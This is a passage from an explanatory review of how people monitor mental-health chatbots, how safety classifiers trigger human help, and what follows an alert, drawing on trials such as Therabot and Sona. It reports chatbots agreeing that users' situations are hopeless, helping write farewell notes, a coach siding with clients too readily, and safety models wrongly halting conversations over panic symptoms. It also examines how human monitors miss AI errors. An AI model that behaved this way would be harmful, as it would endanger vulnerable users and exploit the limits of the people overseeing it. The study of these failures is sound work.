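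Delays forced the team to switch AMIE from one Gemini model to a faster one after 50 chats. If the two models differ in safety, the limit for each is looser still, at about 6%, because each was used in only about 50 chats.

The calculation also holds only if the supervisors recognised every chat that met a stop criterion. If they recognised only half, the true rate could again be as high as 6%. The study did not measure how many problems a supervisor would miss. It also excluded people seeking help with their mental health, so it cannot provide a limit for them.

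*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports a similarly clean result from a pilot of a chatbot for students in group cognitive behavioural therapy. Therapists could monitor the exchanges and would receive an alert if the chatbot generated potentially harmful content, but it triggered no alerts. The chatbot may have been safe, the pilot may have been too small to reveal a problem, or the alerts may not have been sensitive enough.

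### Twenty-eight interventions with Therabot

Monitors had more to do in the Therabot trial. Therabot is a chatbot that draws on several modern forms of cognitive behavioural therapy. Researchers at Dartmouth College built it by further training a language model on mental health dialogues curated by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to four weeks with Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

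The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, reports that scores on a standard depression questionnaire fell by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waiting list after four weeks. After eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. A drop of five points is usually enough for a patient to notice a real difference. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, by about 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

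The trial was not blind, the follow-up was short, and about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat. Because staff supervised everyone's conversations with Therabot, the results do not show what would have happened without monitoring.

Trained staff checked all of Therabot's replies, but only after the software had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct a reply. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that one of the researchers, Jacobson, personally monitored all the messages.

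A participant could therefore read a bad reply, and perhaps act on it, before anyone corrected it. How much this matters depends on the delay. For comparison, Brodeur and colleagues describe Alan Health's chatbot, Mo, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes.

The 28 interventions were rare compared with the number of messages staff had to review. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff stepped in about once every 1,000 replies and corrected a wrong answer about once every 2,100. These figures include only the problems staff noticed, so the actual number could be higher.

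Later summaries can easily overlook this work. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* reports that the Therabot trial noted no adverse events. That can be true even with 28 interventions, since a bad reply that someone corrects in time may do no lasting harm. But a clinic that looked only at adverse events might conclude that it didn't need the staff.

### Watching for something rare

People tend to do badly when they must read 1,000 acceptable replies for each one that needs action. The classic evidence comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps, and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

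Reading a conversation is more absorbing than watching a pointer, so a counsellor's attention may last longer. But anyone looking at the clock can recognise a double step, while a harmful reply is harder to spot because it may be as fluent and kind as the replies around it. Mackworth's result is a good reason to test how long monitors stay alert, but we cannot infer the number of minutes from it.

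The Boston study barely tested this. Seven physicians shared 100 chats over several months, or about 14 each, and spoke to the patient at the end of each one. A monitor at a busy service might watch 14 chats in a day.

A monitor who notices a problem must also take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers give the routine work to the machine and leave the operator to watch it and deal with whatever it cannot handle. The operator gets little practice, yet has to step in at the hardest moments, and must first work out what has been going on.

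The man who had not slept for a week might chat with an app for 40 minutes before mentioning that he has been saving up his tablets. The counsellor on duty would have had the conversation on her screen throughout, but she would not have chosen any of the questions and might not have wondered why he avoided one of them. She would then have to assess his risk and write to him in a style he doesn't know. The Boston physicians never had to take over a chat, so their study does not show how well they would have done it.

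There is also some evidence that clinicians' skills decline when they work with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

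The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall. It also looked at a visual skill that doctors were still using every day, with and without help. A counsellor who only monitors a chatbot would get less practice than those doctors, which makes a loss of skill more likely, but nobody has shown that this happens to counsellors.

### When the advice is wrong

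A person monitoring the AI may accept a bad answer because it came from the AI, even if they are alert and experienced. The g-AMIE trial could not detect this automation bias, but researchers have measured it by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT or ignore it. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The group assigned faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy.

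Physicians can also give up a correct answer they have already written down. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant the researchers had built, and the sources it cited. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

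With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The closest equivalent to a monitor's task is the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (64.6%).

The wrong answers that misled physicians mostly seemed well sourced. When physicians thought that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 decisions. When they saw no support, they kept it in 23 of 25. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some physicians may have judged the citations generously because the answer had already persuaded them. The numbers are also small and come from multiple-choice questions, where nobody's health was at stake.

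An earlier experiment with mammograms found a much stronger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

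The effect can also be small. In a randomised trial of software that reads lung tissue slides, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These were a real model's own mistakes, and some may have been easy to spot. The mammogram researchers chose which errors to include and made them frequent, so their figures show how badly clinicians can be misled but do not predict how often this will happen in practice.

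Counselling may be closer to the worse end of this range. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check, and that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with a wrong answer. A pathologist can check an answer by looking at the slide again, but a counsellor has nothing comparable to consult when judging whether a chatbot should have asked a question or offered comfort, and two experienced colleagues might disagree.

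The comparison is indirect, though. The people in these experiments wanted help with their own decisions, whereas a monitor's whole job is to look for faults in what the AI has written. That might make her more suspicious, but it also means she always sees the AI's answer, often before she has had time to think of one herself.

### How many errors get past a reviewer

The number of errors that a reviewer misses depends on the number of replies, the AI's error rate and the share of errors she catches:

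errors missed = replies × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a service sends 10,000 replies a week and 100 of them (1%) contain an error that a clinician would want to correct. A reviewer who catches 90% of these errors misses 10. If she catches 65%, roughly the rate at which the dermatology physicians resisted CORA's wrong answers, she misses 35. The rates in the table are assumptions to show how the quantities interact.

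| | Errors in 10,000 replies | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, alert reviewer | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 1% error rate, less alert reviewer | 100 | 65% | 35 |
| 0.2% error rate, less alert reviewer | 20 | 65% | 7 |
| 0.2% error rate, reviewer who has stopped expecting errors | 20 | 30% | 14 |

Better software makes fewer errors, but it also gives the reviewer fewer reasons to stay alert. In the last row, the AI makes a fifth as many errors as in the first, yet more errors get past the reviewer. This outcome is possible but not inevitable. If her catch rate stays at 65%, patients are better off with the better software and a less alert reviewer than they were with the worse software and an alert one.

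The same reasoning suggests that the count of 13 corrections for Therabot could understate its errors. If staff caught 65% of the wrong answers, there were 20 in all and they missed seven. If they caught 90%, they missed one or two. Staff read the replies after Therabot had sent them, so even the errors they caught had already reached participants.

A second reader helps if the two readers tend to miss different errors. Someone who catches 65% of what the first reader missed would reduce 35 remaining errors to about 12. But a fluent, reassuring reply may fool both readers for the same reason, and the second may not read it at all. In Boston, the clinician was supposed to receive the transcript before seeing the patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or its summary.

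### Keeping the reviewer alert

Mackworth tested shorter shifts and found that volunteers who rested for half an hour after every half hour of watching largely kept up their performance. A chat service could limit how long a monitor works without a break, but it should change monitors between conversations where it can, because someone who takes over partway through knows even less about the conversation than the person they replace. The clock experiments do not establish how long a service's shifts should be. Instead of watching continuously, some services have clinicians read a sample of conversations afterwards.

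**Seeded errors.** Airport security services add false images of weapons to X-rays of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many of these images they miss. A service whose staff read replies after the software has sent them could do the same by adding invented transcripts with known errors to the queue. This is harder with live monitoring. The service would have to hire actors to play patients, because nobody should deliberately give a real patient a bad answer. The ChatGPT trial shows that researchers can insert convincing errors, but they did so to measure physicians' vulnerability, not to find out whether regular practice with such errors makes chatbot monitors more alert. Even if it doesn't, seeding would let a service estimate what share of errors its staff catch, which it needs to know to interpret a week without interventions.

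**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** The evidence here is better, but only partly encouraging. The dermatology physicians answered before seeing CORA's answer, yet still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA wrongly disagreed. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so the physicians might have done worse without this precaution. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Physicians diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

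In a live chat, the monitor would need a few seconds to decide how she would reply before the software's answer appeared. Pausing for every message would slow the conversation until it resembled review before release. She could do it at a few important points, such as the first mention of self-harm, if the software could recognise them.

Highlighting passages in a conversation could direct a tired reviewer to the sentence that matters. Clare R, a chatbot in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, does this with software that deliberately flags too much potentially harmful content for human review. The reviewer then sees possible problems more often, which may help her stay alert, but she may also get used to dismissing them.

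Explanations have a poor record of helping clinicians catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. CORA's citations were also a kind of explanation, and physicians were most likely to give up a correct answer when they found the citations convincing.

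Researchers have also tried showing physicians how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six written cases. According to Decentrialz's listing of the trial, the nudge combines the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. Such a signal can only help if the software tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In the Boston clinic, AMIE's confidence rose as each conversation went on, but Brodeur and colleagues found no association between its confidence and the accuracy of its diagnoses. A colour code based on that confidence would not have helped the supervisors decide which diagnoses to doubt.

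## How does a backup design recognise that a person is needed?

The developer of a backup design has to decide what will trigger human involvement before knowing what any user will say. The trigger can be an answer on a questionnaire, a phrase on a word list, a request from the user or a flag from a safety classifier, and one product can use several of these.

### Four kinds of trigger

Sona, the chatbot that alerts counsellors to signs of suicidal thinking, uses a classifier and the PHQ-9, a standard set of nine questions about depression. The last question asks how often in the past two weeks the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer other than "not at all" alerts the counsellors. Sona displays the questions as fixed text, so the AI cannot reword them or misjudge the answers.

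That question flags many people because it covers passive thoughts about death as well as active thoughts of suicide. In Glasner and colleagues' second group, the questionnaire produced 234 of the 284 alerts. Counsellors asked the people they reached after either kind of alert more specific questions about suicide, and 30 of the 71 completed assessments were negative. Some of these people may not have wanted to tell a stranger about suicidal thoughts. The app had also warned everyone beforehand that a worrying answer would lead to a call, which may have led others to answer "not at all".

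A questionnaire can only detect what someone is willing to report on the day they fill it in, but the service can choose that day. Sona scheduled its questionnaire for hours when counsellors were on duty. Only three of the 234 questionnaire alerts came at a weekend, when no counsellors were on duty, compared with eight of the 50 alerts from conversations.

A backup design can search the user's messages for a list of phrases such as "kill myself". The paper *CuentosIE* describes Replika, a companion chatbot, as recognising keywords associated with distress and referring users who seem suicidal to specialist care. This kind of search works instantly, and anyone can inspect the list. But it would flag a user who writes "my commute makes me want to kill myself", and it would miss one who writes that he hasn't slept for a week and sees no point in anything.

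A user can also ask for a person. Grow Therapy's AI coach, for example, gives clients a link for messaging their therapist. The service doesn't have to detect the need and has little reason to question the request, but this does not help people who don't ask because they are ashamed, confused or determined not to be stopped.

Unlike a word list, a safety classifier can use context. Most safety classifiers are now language models with written instructions about what to look for. Grow Therapy and Sona both use this kind, but their classifiers check the conversation at different times.

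### Reading during the conversation or after it

At Grow Therapy, two language models receive each client message at the same time. One drafts the coach's reply while the other checks for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. The client sees the reply only if the safety model finds nothing serious enough to pause the conversation.

Scult and colleagues also describe a milder response to less serious concerns, which gives the safety model an option between doing nothing and stopping the conversation. If a client mentions conflict with a partner, for example, the coach may ask whether they feel safe at home and encourage them to contact people they trust.

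Sona's classifier reads the complete transcript after the conversation has ended. The version that Glasner and colleagues tested ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The classifier raises an alert if it finds evidence of suicidal thinking, current or imminent self-harm, or imminent harm to someone else. It also receives summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but these cannot trigger an alert without evidence in the current one.

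Suppose the sleepless man mentions five minutes into a 45-minute chat that he has been saving up his tablets. Grow Therapy's software could stop the conversation before he receives another reply. Sona's classifier would not check the message until the chat ended 40 minutes later, and the roughly 11 minutes that counsellors took to respond would start only then. Until a counsellor responded, he would have only the chatbot's replies. Sona is instructed to respond to direct disclosures and to ask a safety question when several indirect signs, such as hopelessness and giving away possessions, occur together.

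The one advantage of waiting is that a classifier that reads the whole transcript can use what the man says later to interpret what he said at the start. A classifier that reads each message as it arrives has to decide with less information. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder the earlier decision is.

CRADLE-Dialogue is a test made up of 600 dialogues, each about 15 turns long, that GPT-5 generated from Reddit posts. In each one, a person talks to a listener such as a friend, therapist or teacher. Four mental health professionals marked the turn at which a crisis became explicit and any earlier ambiguous hint. The researchers scored language models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are right.

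Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.70 when it only had to name the right crises somewhere in the dialogue, and 0.57 when it also had to find the right turn. Nearly all the other models also scored lower when they had to find the turn. These scores look low partly because the models had to identify the type of crisis and whether it was past or current. A service that only has to decide whether to call someone may not need those details. The models are also older than the one in Sona's classifier.

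### Sona's test

Glasner and colleagues used the same 600 dialogues to test Sona's classifier, without changing it for the purpose. They reported two standard measures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of conversations needing an alert in which the classifier raises one. It flagged all 58 dialogues with current, active suicidal thinking, a sensitivity of 100% (95% confidence interval 93.8% to 100%).
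- **Specificity** is the share of conversations not needing an alert that the classifier leaves alone. It left alone 307 of 309 clearly negative dialogues, a specificity of 99.4% (95% confidence interval 97.7% to 99.8%).

The staff who answer alerts need to know something else, which is how many of the alerts are right. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the danger is:

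positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

In the test, 58 of 60 alerts were correct, or 97%. But the test contained about one active case for every five clear negatives, and active cases would be far rarer in a real service. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 conversations show active suicidal thinking. If the classifier performs as it did in the test, it finds all 100 and wrongly flags 2 in every 309 of the other 99,900, or about 650. Staff then receive about 750 alerts, of which 13% are correct.

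| In 100,000 conversations, 100 with active suicidal thinking | Test result | Lower confidence limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 93.8% |
| Specificity | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| True alerts | 100 | 94 |
| Missed cases | 0 | 6 |
| False alerts | about 650 | about 2,300 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 4% |

At the upper confidence limit for specificity, there would be about 200 false alerts, and a third of all alerts would be correct. The test is too small for a service to know which of these workloads to expect. The result also depends on assuming that one conversation in 1,000 shows active suicidal thinking. If one in 100 did, there would be 1,000 true alerts and about 640 false ones.

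The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged conversations that are safe, is less useful here because almost every conversation is safe. It would exceed 99.99% even at the lower confidence limits, but a classifier that never raised an alert would still score 99.9%.

### The dialogues left out of the test

Of the 600 dialogues, 58 were active cases and 309 were clear negatives. Glasner and colleagues counted a dialogue as negative only if it had no confirmed current crisis and no hint of one. The remaining 233 dialogues fell in between, containing passive thoughts of death, current self-harm, violence at home or an early hint that nobody could yet classify, for example.

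Only 160 of the 600 dialogues had no crisis label of any kind, so the other 149 negatives must have mentioned a past crisis, such as an old assault. A classifier needs some discrimination to avoid flagging those. However, false alerts are most likely in conversations that sound worrying without being emergencies, and the test excluded most of these.

Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 conversations are ambiguous in this way and the classifier flags a fifth of them. That adds 1,000 alerts, more than all the others combined. Some would warrant a call, because a person with passive thoughts of death may well want one, but staff would have to deal with all of them.

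The omission may also make the sensitivity look better than it is. Sona's classifier is supposed to alert staff to any suicidal thinking and to current self-harm. The 100% figure covers only active suicidal thinking, so it does not measure how often the classifier misses someone who cuts herself or who wishes she would not wake up.

Clinicians also looked for missed cases among Sona's real users and found none, but they read only the conversations of people who had already triggered an alert or given a worrying answer on the questionnaire. Anyone who answered "not at all" and then hinted at suicide in a way the classifier missed would not have been in that group. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say what proportion of disclosures the classifier missed.

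### What the chatbot says in the meantime

Researchers have tested chatbots' replies more often than the classifiers behind them. Tests of the replies matter for a backup design because the user has only the chatbot until a person arrives.

In the best-known early study, *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (2025), Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski sent 29 chatbots a series of messages describing increasing suicidal risk. None met their criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a relaxed standard, and the other 14 were inadequate. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that the most common error was a wrong emergency number. Many apps gave American numbers when they didn't know the user's location, and only slightly more than half gave the right local number after the user named a country.

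Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 conversations in which the non-profit Transluce simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, but most were too willing to help with a task, such as writing a farewell note, when the user's distress should have been obvious.

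*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared current products more directly. The researchers, from Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six people in crisis, from a teenager to an elderly widow. Each character had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. GPT-5.4 scored 960 conversations of 20 turns each for whether the chatbot recognised the risk and for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless.

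| | Conversations in which it fully recognised the risk | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 82.5% |
| Character.AI (three characters) and Replika | 44–58% | 76.7–92.5% |

Grok recognised the risk about as often as Claude did, but its replies were harmful far more often. Across the general-purpose models, recognition was only weakly associated with fewer harmful replies. Showing that a chatbot recognises suicidal thinking therefore does not show that it is safe to leave a user alone with the chatbot. The companion apps pointed users towards crisis help in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose models.

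Replika, the Character.AI characters, Claude and Grok all recognised the risk less often once the user had a plan. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because a chatbot could not get full marks if it missed even one message about a plan. The study also relied on a single AI judge, from the same company as GPT-5.5. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used but did not check its individual verdicts. The large gap between the companion apps and the best general-purpose models is therefore more convincing than the small one between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

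### Hints, long conversations and other languages

Many people never say outright that they are thinking of suicide. In one dialogue that Byun and colleagues tested, the user says they are "officially 100 days clean", which implies past self-harm. All six models whose answers the paper shows missed this. In another dialogue, a woman describes abuse by her ex in the past tense, and all six models labelled it as over, although the clinicians judged it to be continuing.

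Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tests by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide. The six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

One remedy is for the chatbot to respond to an ambiguous sign with a direct question about safety, as both Sona and the Grow Therapy coach can do. The user's reply can give the classifier clearer evidence, but this only helps if the chatbot detects the sign and the user answers honestly.

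Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, found that language models became less accurate at distinguishing suicidal statements from others as a conversation got longer. They inserted 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, up to 200 turns into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations, then asked 49 models and eight clinicians to classify them. The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 both at the start and at turn 200.

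Eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored clinicians at turn 200, so this doesn't mean that clinicians would make better classifiers. The conversation's content also mattered more than its length alone, and among the strongest models, restating the instructions recovered most of the loss in therapy transcripts. A separate classifier that receives its instructions afresh each time may therefore hold up better than the chatbot, which has to keep following its safety rules through hours of conversation.

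There is much less evidence about languages other than English. Sona's participants all spoke English, as do the characters in CRADLE-Dialogue. Liao and colleagues gave their characters a Singaporean way of speaking that draws on English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, but did not compare the results by language. *SLIP & ETHICS* (2026), a paper about an AI companion app, lists detecting indirect suicidal thinking in agglutinative languages as future work. These languages, which include Turkish and Korean, build long words by adding endings. In Turkish, *ölmek istiyorum* means "I want to die" and *ölmek istemiyorum* means "I don't want to die", so a search for *ölmek* alone would flag both. A language model should easily tell these two phrases apart, but testing it in English does not measure how well it recognises hints in Turkish.

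### Dangers that a suicide trigger misses

Sona's classifier screens for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a user who becomes convinced over several weeks that his neighbours are sending him coded messages might never trigger an alert. Grow Therapy's safety model does screen for psychotic symptoms, but it evaluates one conversation at a time, and such a belief may develop gradually across many.

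*It is the journey not the destination*, a viewpoint from King's College London, argues that risk often builds up as the user sleeps less, withdraws from other people and becomes absorbed in the chatbot, although no single message is plainly unsafe. Sona's classifier receives summaries of earlier conversations that could reveal this pattern, but it is not allowed to raise an alert based on the summaries alone.

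Mania, a state of abnormally high energy and poor judgement, is hard to spot for the same reason. The companion app described in *SLIP & ETHICS* still missed two of eight days of elevated energy. The paper suggests looking for patterns across several entries instead of using a larger model on each one.

Grow Therapy's safety model looks for danger signs in what clients write, so it may miss bad advice from the coach. A client who complains about a friend with bipolar disorder has written nothing alarming, even if the coach then encourages her to end the friendship. Scult and colleagues use a similar invented conversation as an example of unacceptable coaching. They say that reviewers reading their own coach's conversations afterwards found it siding with clients too readily. A service could also check each reply before sending it, as g-AMIE's guardrail agent does, but it would first have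 to define bad advice, which is harder than defining a suicide threat.

### False alerts

An unnecessary alert can harm the user as well as waste a clinician's time. Clinicians at Grow Therapy found that the safety model was sending people to crisis resources when they described symptoms of panic. Panic attacks can cause breathlessness and a fear of dying, so a client who typed that she felt about to die might have wanted help with her breathing. Instead, the software could stop the conversation, show her a suicide line and block her from using the coach until her therapist restored access.

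The company then adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced unnecessary interruptions without compromising the detection of real danger, but they give no figures for either. The figures matter because a higher threshold normally misses more real cases. A safety model that better separates real cases from false alarms can avoid this, for instance by distinguishing a fear of death from a wish to die.

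Monitoring each message also creates more opportunities for false alerts than reading each transcript once. If a safety model wrongly flagged 2 in 309 harmless messages, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 9% of harmless conversations with 15 client messages. Errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the real share would probably be lower. But a specificity that is tolerable for checking whole conversations may be far too low for checking each message.

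People may become more guarded after a false alert. Glasner and colleagues suggest that some of Sona's users may have underreported suicidal thoughts or avoided calls to escape further contact. One interviewee was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts' numbers to someone who had called unexpectedly.

Even without an alert, a chatbot can withdraw from someone who needs to talk. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) found that one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk. This is the opposite of good clinical practice, and users may experience it as rejection. If the classifier is wrong, a safety check-in that keeps the conversation going does less damage than ending it.

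The number of alerts also depends on which model the developer chooses. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a tool for assessing chatbot safety, used three models to look for a crisis in the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged 16.2%, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. The models disagreed on only 6.8% of items, mostly because some flagged more readily than others, but Claude still raised about 50% more flags than GPT-5. A service that switches models to save money could therefore change its counsellors' workload and the number of people it misses, even if its written instructions stay the same.

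## What happens after an alert is raised?

An alert helps only if a person acts on it and the user responds. Glasner and colleagues give the most detailed account of these steps in their Sona study, which documented what counsellors did after every alert in two groups of users.

### From the alert to the phone call

In April 2026, 624 adults downloaded Sona and completed its opening questionnaires, and another 650 did so in July. The researchers recruited them through Prolific and CloudResearch, websites where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone lived in the United States, spoke English and had a job or health insurance. The July group also had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because the researchers wanted enough people to mention suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. The researchers used the classifier only in July, so all the April alerts came from the questionnaire.

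Counsellors covered weekdays from 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. Eastern time in phase 1, and 24 hours a day, five days a week, in phase 2. The protocol had six steps:

1. Sona alerted the counsellors through a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging app. Anyone who had given a worrying questionnaire answer also saw a message saying that a team member would contact them, with details of 988, the US suicide and crisis line.
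2. The first available counsellor claimed the case by posting an "eyes" emoji, then phoned the user.
3. If the user answered, the counsellor asked the four Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, which cover recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempt. A "yes" to any of them led to a fifth question, about whether the user was having thoughts of suicide at that moment. A "yes" to the fifth made the result "acute positive".
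4. After any positive result, the counsellor was supposed to assess the danger in more detail and, if appropriate, make a safety plan with the user. This is a short personal guide to warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.
5. If the user did not answer, the counsellor emailed a list of crisis services and tried phoning up to three more times over the next three days. In phase 2, counsellors could also send text messages and ask the screening questions by text.
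6. After an acute positive result, the counsellor tried to keep the user on the phone while a colleague called the emergency contact the user had named at enrolment. If they could not confirm that the user was safe, they asked local emergency services for a welfare check, in which someone visits the person.

The software kept prompting counsellors until they recorded an outcome, and all 365 alerts have a complete record. The researchers logged no delivery failures.

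### How many people the counsellors reached

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the opening questionnaires | 624 | 650 |
| People who triggered at least one alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| People the counsellors reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who completed the screening questions | 22 | 53 |
| People never reached who used the chatbot again | 48 of 56 (86%) | 55 of 99 (56%) |

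The counsellors responded quickly, with an average delay of about 11 minutes in both phases. In half of the phase 1 cases, they first tried to make contact within 5.4 minutes. In phase 2, though, the researchers could calculate the delay for only 91 of the 284 alerts. The longest of these delays was 58 minutes, so the 91 alerts presumably do not include people who triggered an alert on a Saturday and had to wait for the counsellors to return.

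Counsellors never reached most of the people who triggered an alert. In phase 1, only two of the 56 people who were emailed after missing a call acknowledged the email. Text messages did better than email, accounting for 28 of the 98 successful contacts in phase 2, compared with 58 by phone.

The share of people counsellors reached rose from 31% to 42% after the researchers added texting and night cover, but the July group also had more symptoms, and people who triggered several alerts gave counsellors several chances to reach them. The success rate per alert was 35% in phase 2 (98 of 284), only slightly better than in phase 1. The per-alert rate may slightly understate the improvement, since a counsellor who had just spoken to someone had less reason to pursue a second alert.

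Even fewer people received the full help the protocol offered. In phase 2, counsellors carried out 24 detailed safety assessments, and 15 people, fewer than one in ten of those who had triggered an alert, made a safety plan. Many of the others may not have needed a plan. Most of the people reached were already receiving mental health care (18 of 25 in phase 1 and at least 44 of 73 in phase 2).

Some of the people counsellors never reached may have been avoiding the call, but many kept talking to the chatbot. The 48 who returned to it in phase 1 had another 444 conversations, and the 55 in phase 2 had another 546. As Glasner and colleagues point out, this does not show that they were safe, and the study may have given them a reason to keep using the app. But it suggests that the chatbot could help reach them. If someone ignores a call from an unknown number but opens the app that evening,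 the chatbot could explain who phoned and offer a text conversation instead. Glasner and colleagues propose testing safety questions delivered by the chatbot for people counsellors cannot reach.

The study cannot show whether the calls helped anyone, because it lacked a comparison group that received no calls. Of the people in phase 2 who reported suicidal thoughts at the start and answered the questionnaire again after 30 days, 54% no longer reported any. But suicidal thoughts come and go, so some of these people may have improved without the calls, and 38% of the original group did not complete the second questionnaire.

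This evaluation is not independent, because its authors have a link to a digital therapeutics company. They describe the calls as part of Sona's standing safety protocol, but say that keeping them as a regular part of the service will require dedicated clinical staff. Paying customers might therefore not get the same response as study participants.

### The acute case

Only one of the 75 people who completed the screening questions had an acute positive result. This participant had triggered an alert on the opening questionnaire, and counsellors had tried several times to reach them by phone, email and text without success.

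Thirty days later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered another alert. The participant again did not answer the phone but did reply to text messages. In response to the screening questions, the participant reported current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan, but declined both the detailed assessment and a safety plan. The counsellor sent details of crisis services and tried unsuccessfully to reach the emergency contact.

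The counsellor judged that the danger might be immediate and asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check. The service coordinated with local police, who found the participant and spoke to them in person. The participant said they did not intend suicide and received information about local services. Nobody took the participant to hospital, and the county service followed up afterwards.

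The protocol worked in the end, but contact came a month after the first alert. The counsellors might never have learned about the plan if the study had not scheduled a second questionnaire, or if they had only used the phone. No one can say whether the welfare check prevented a death, or whether the participant was already in danger when the first calls went unanswered.

### Different kinds of handoff

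Designers use "escalation" for responses that require very different things of the user. When a tool only displays a hotline number, the user has to make the call, and may be exhausted, ashamed or frightened. A welfare check can go ahead even if the user objects.

| Handoff | What has to happen next | Who learns of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline number on screen | The user calls, texts or opens a chat | Nobody, unless the user makes contact |
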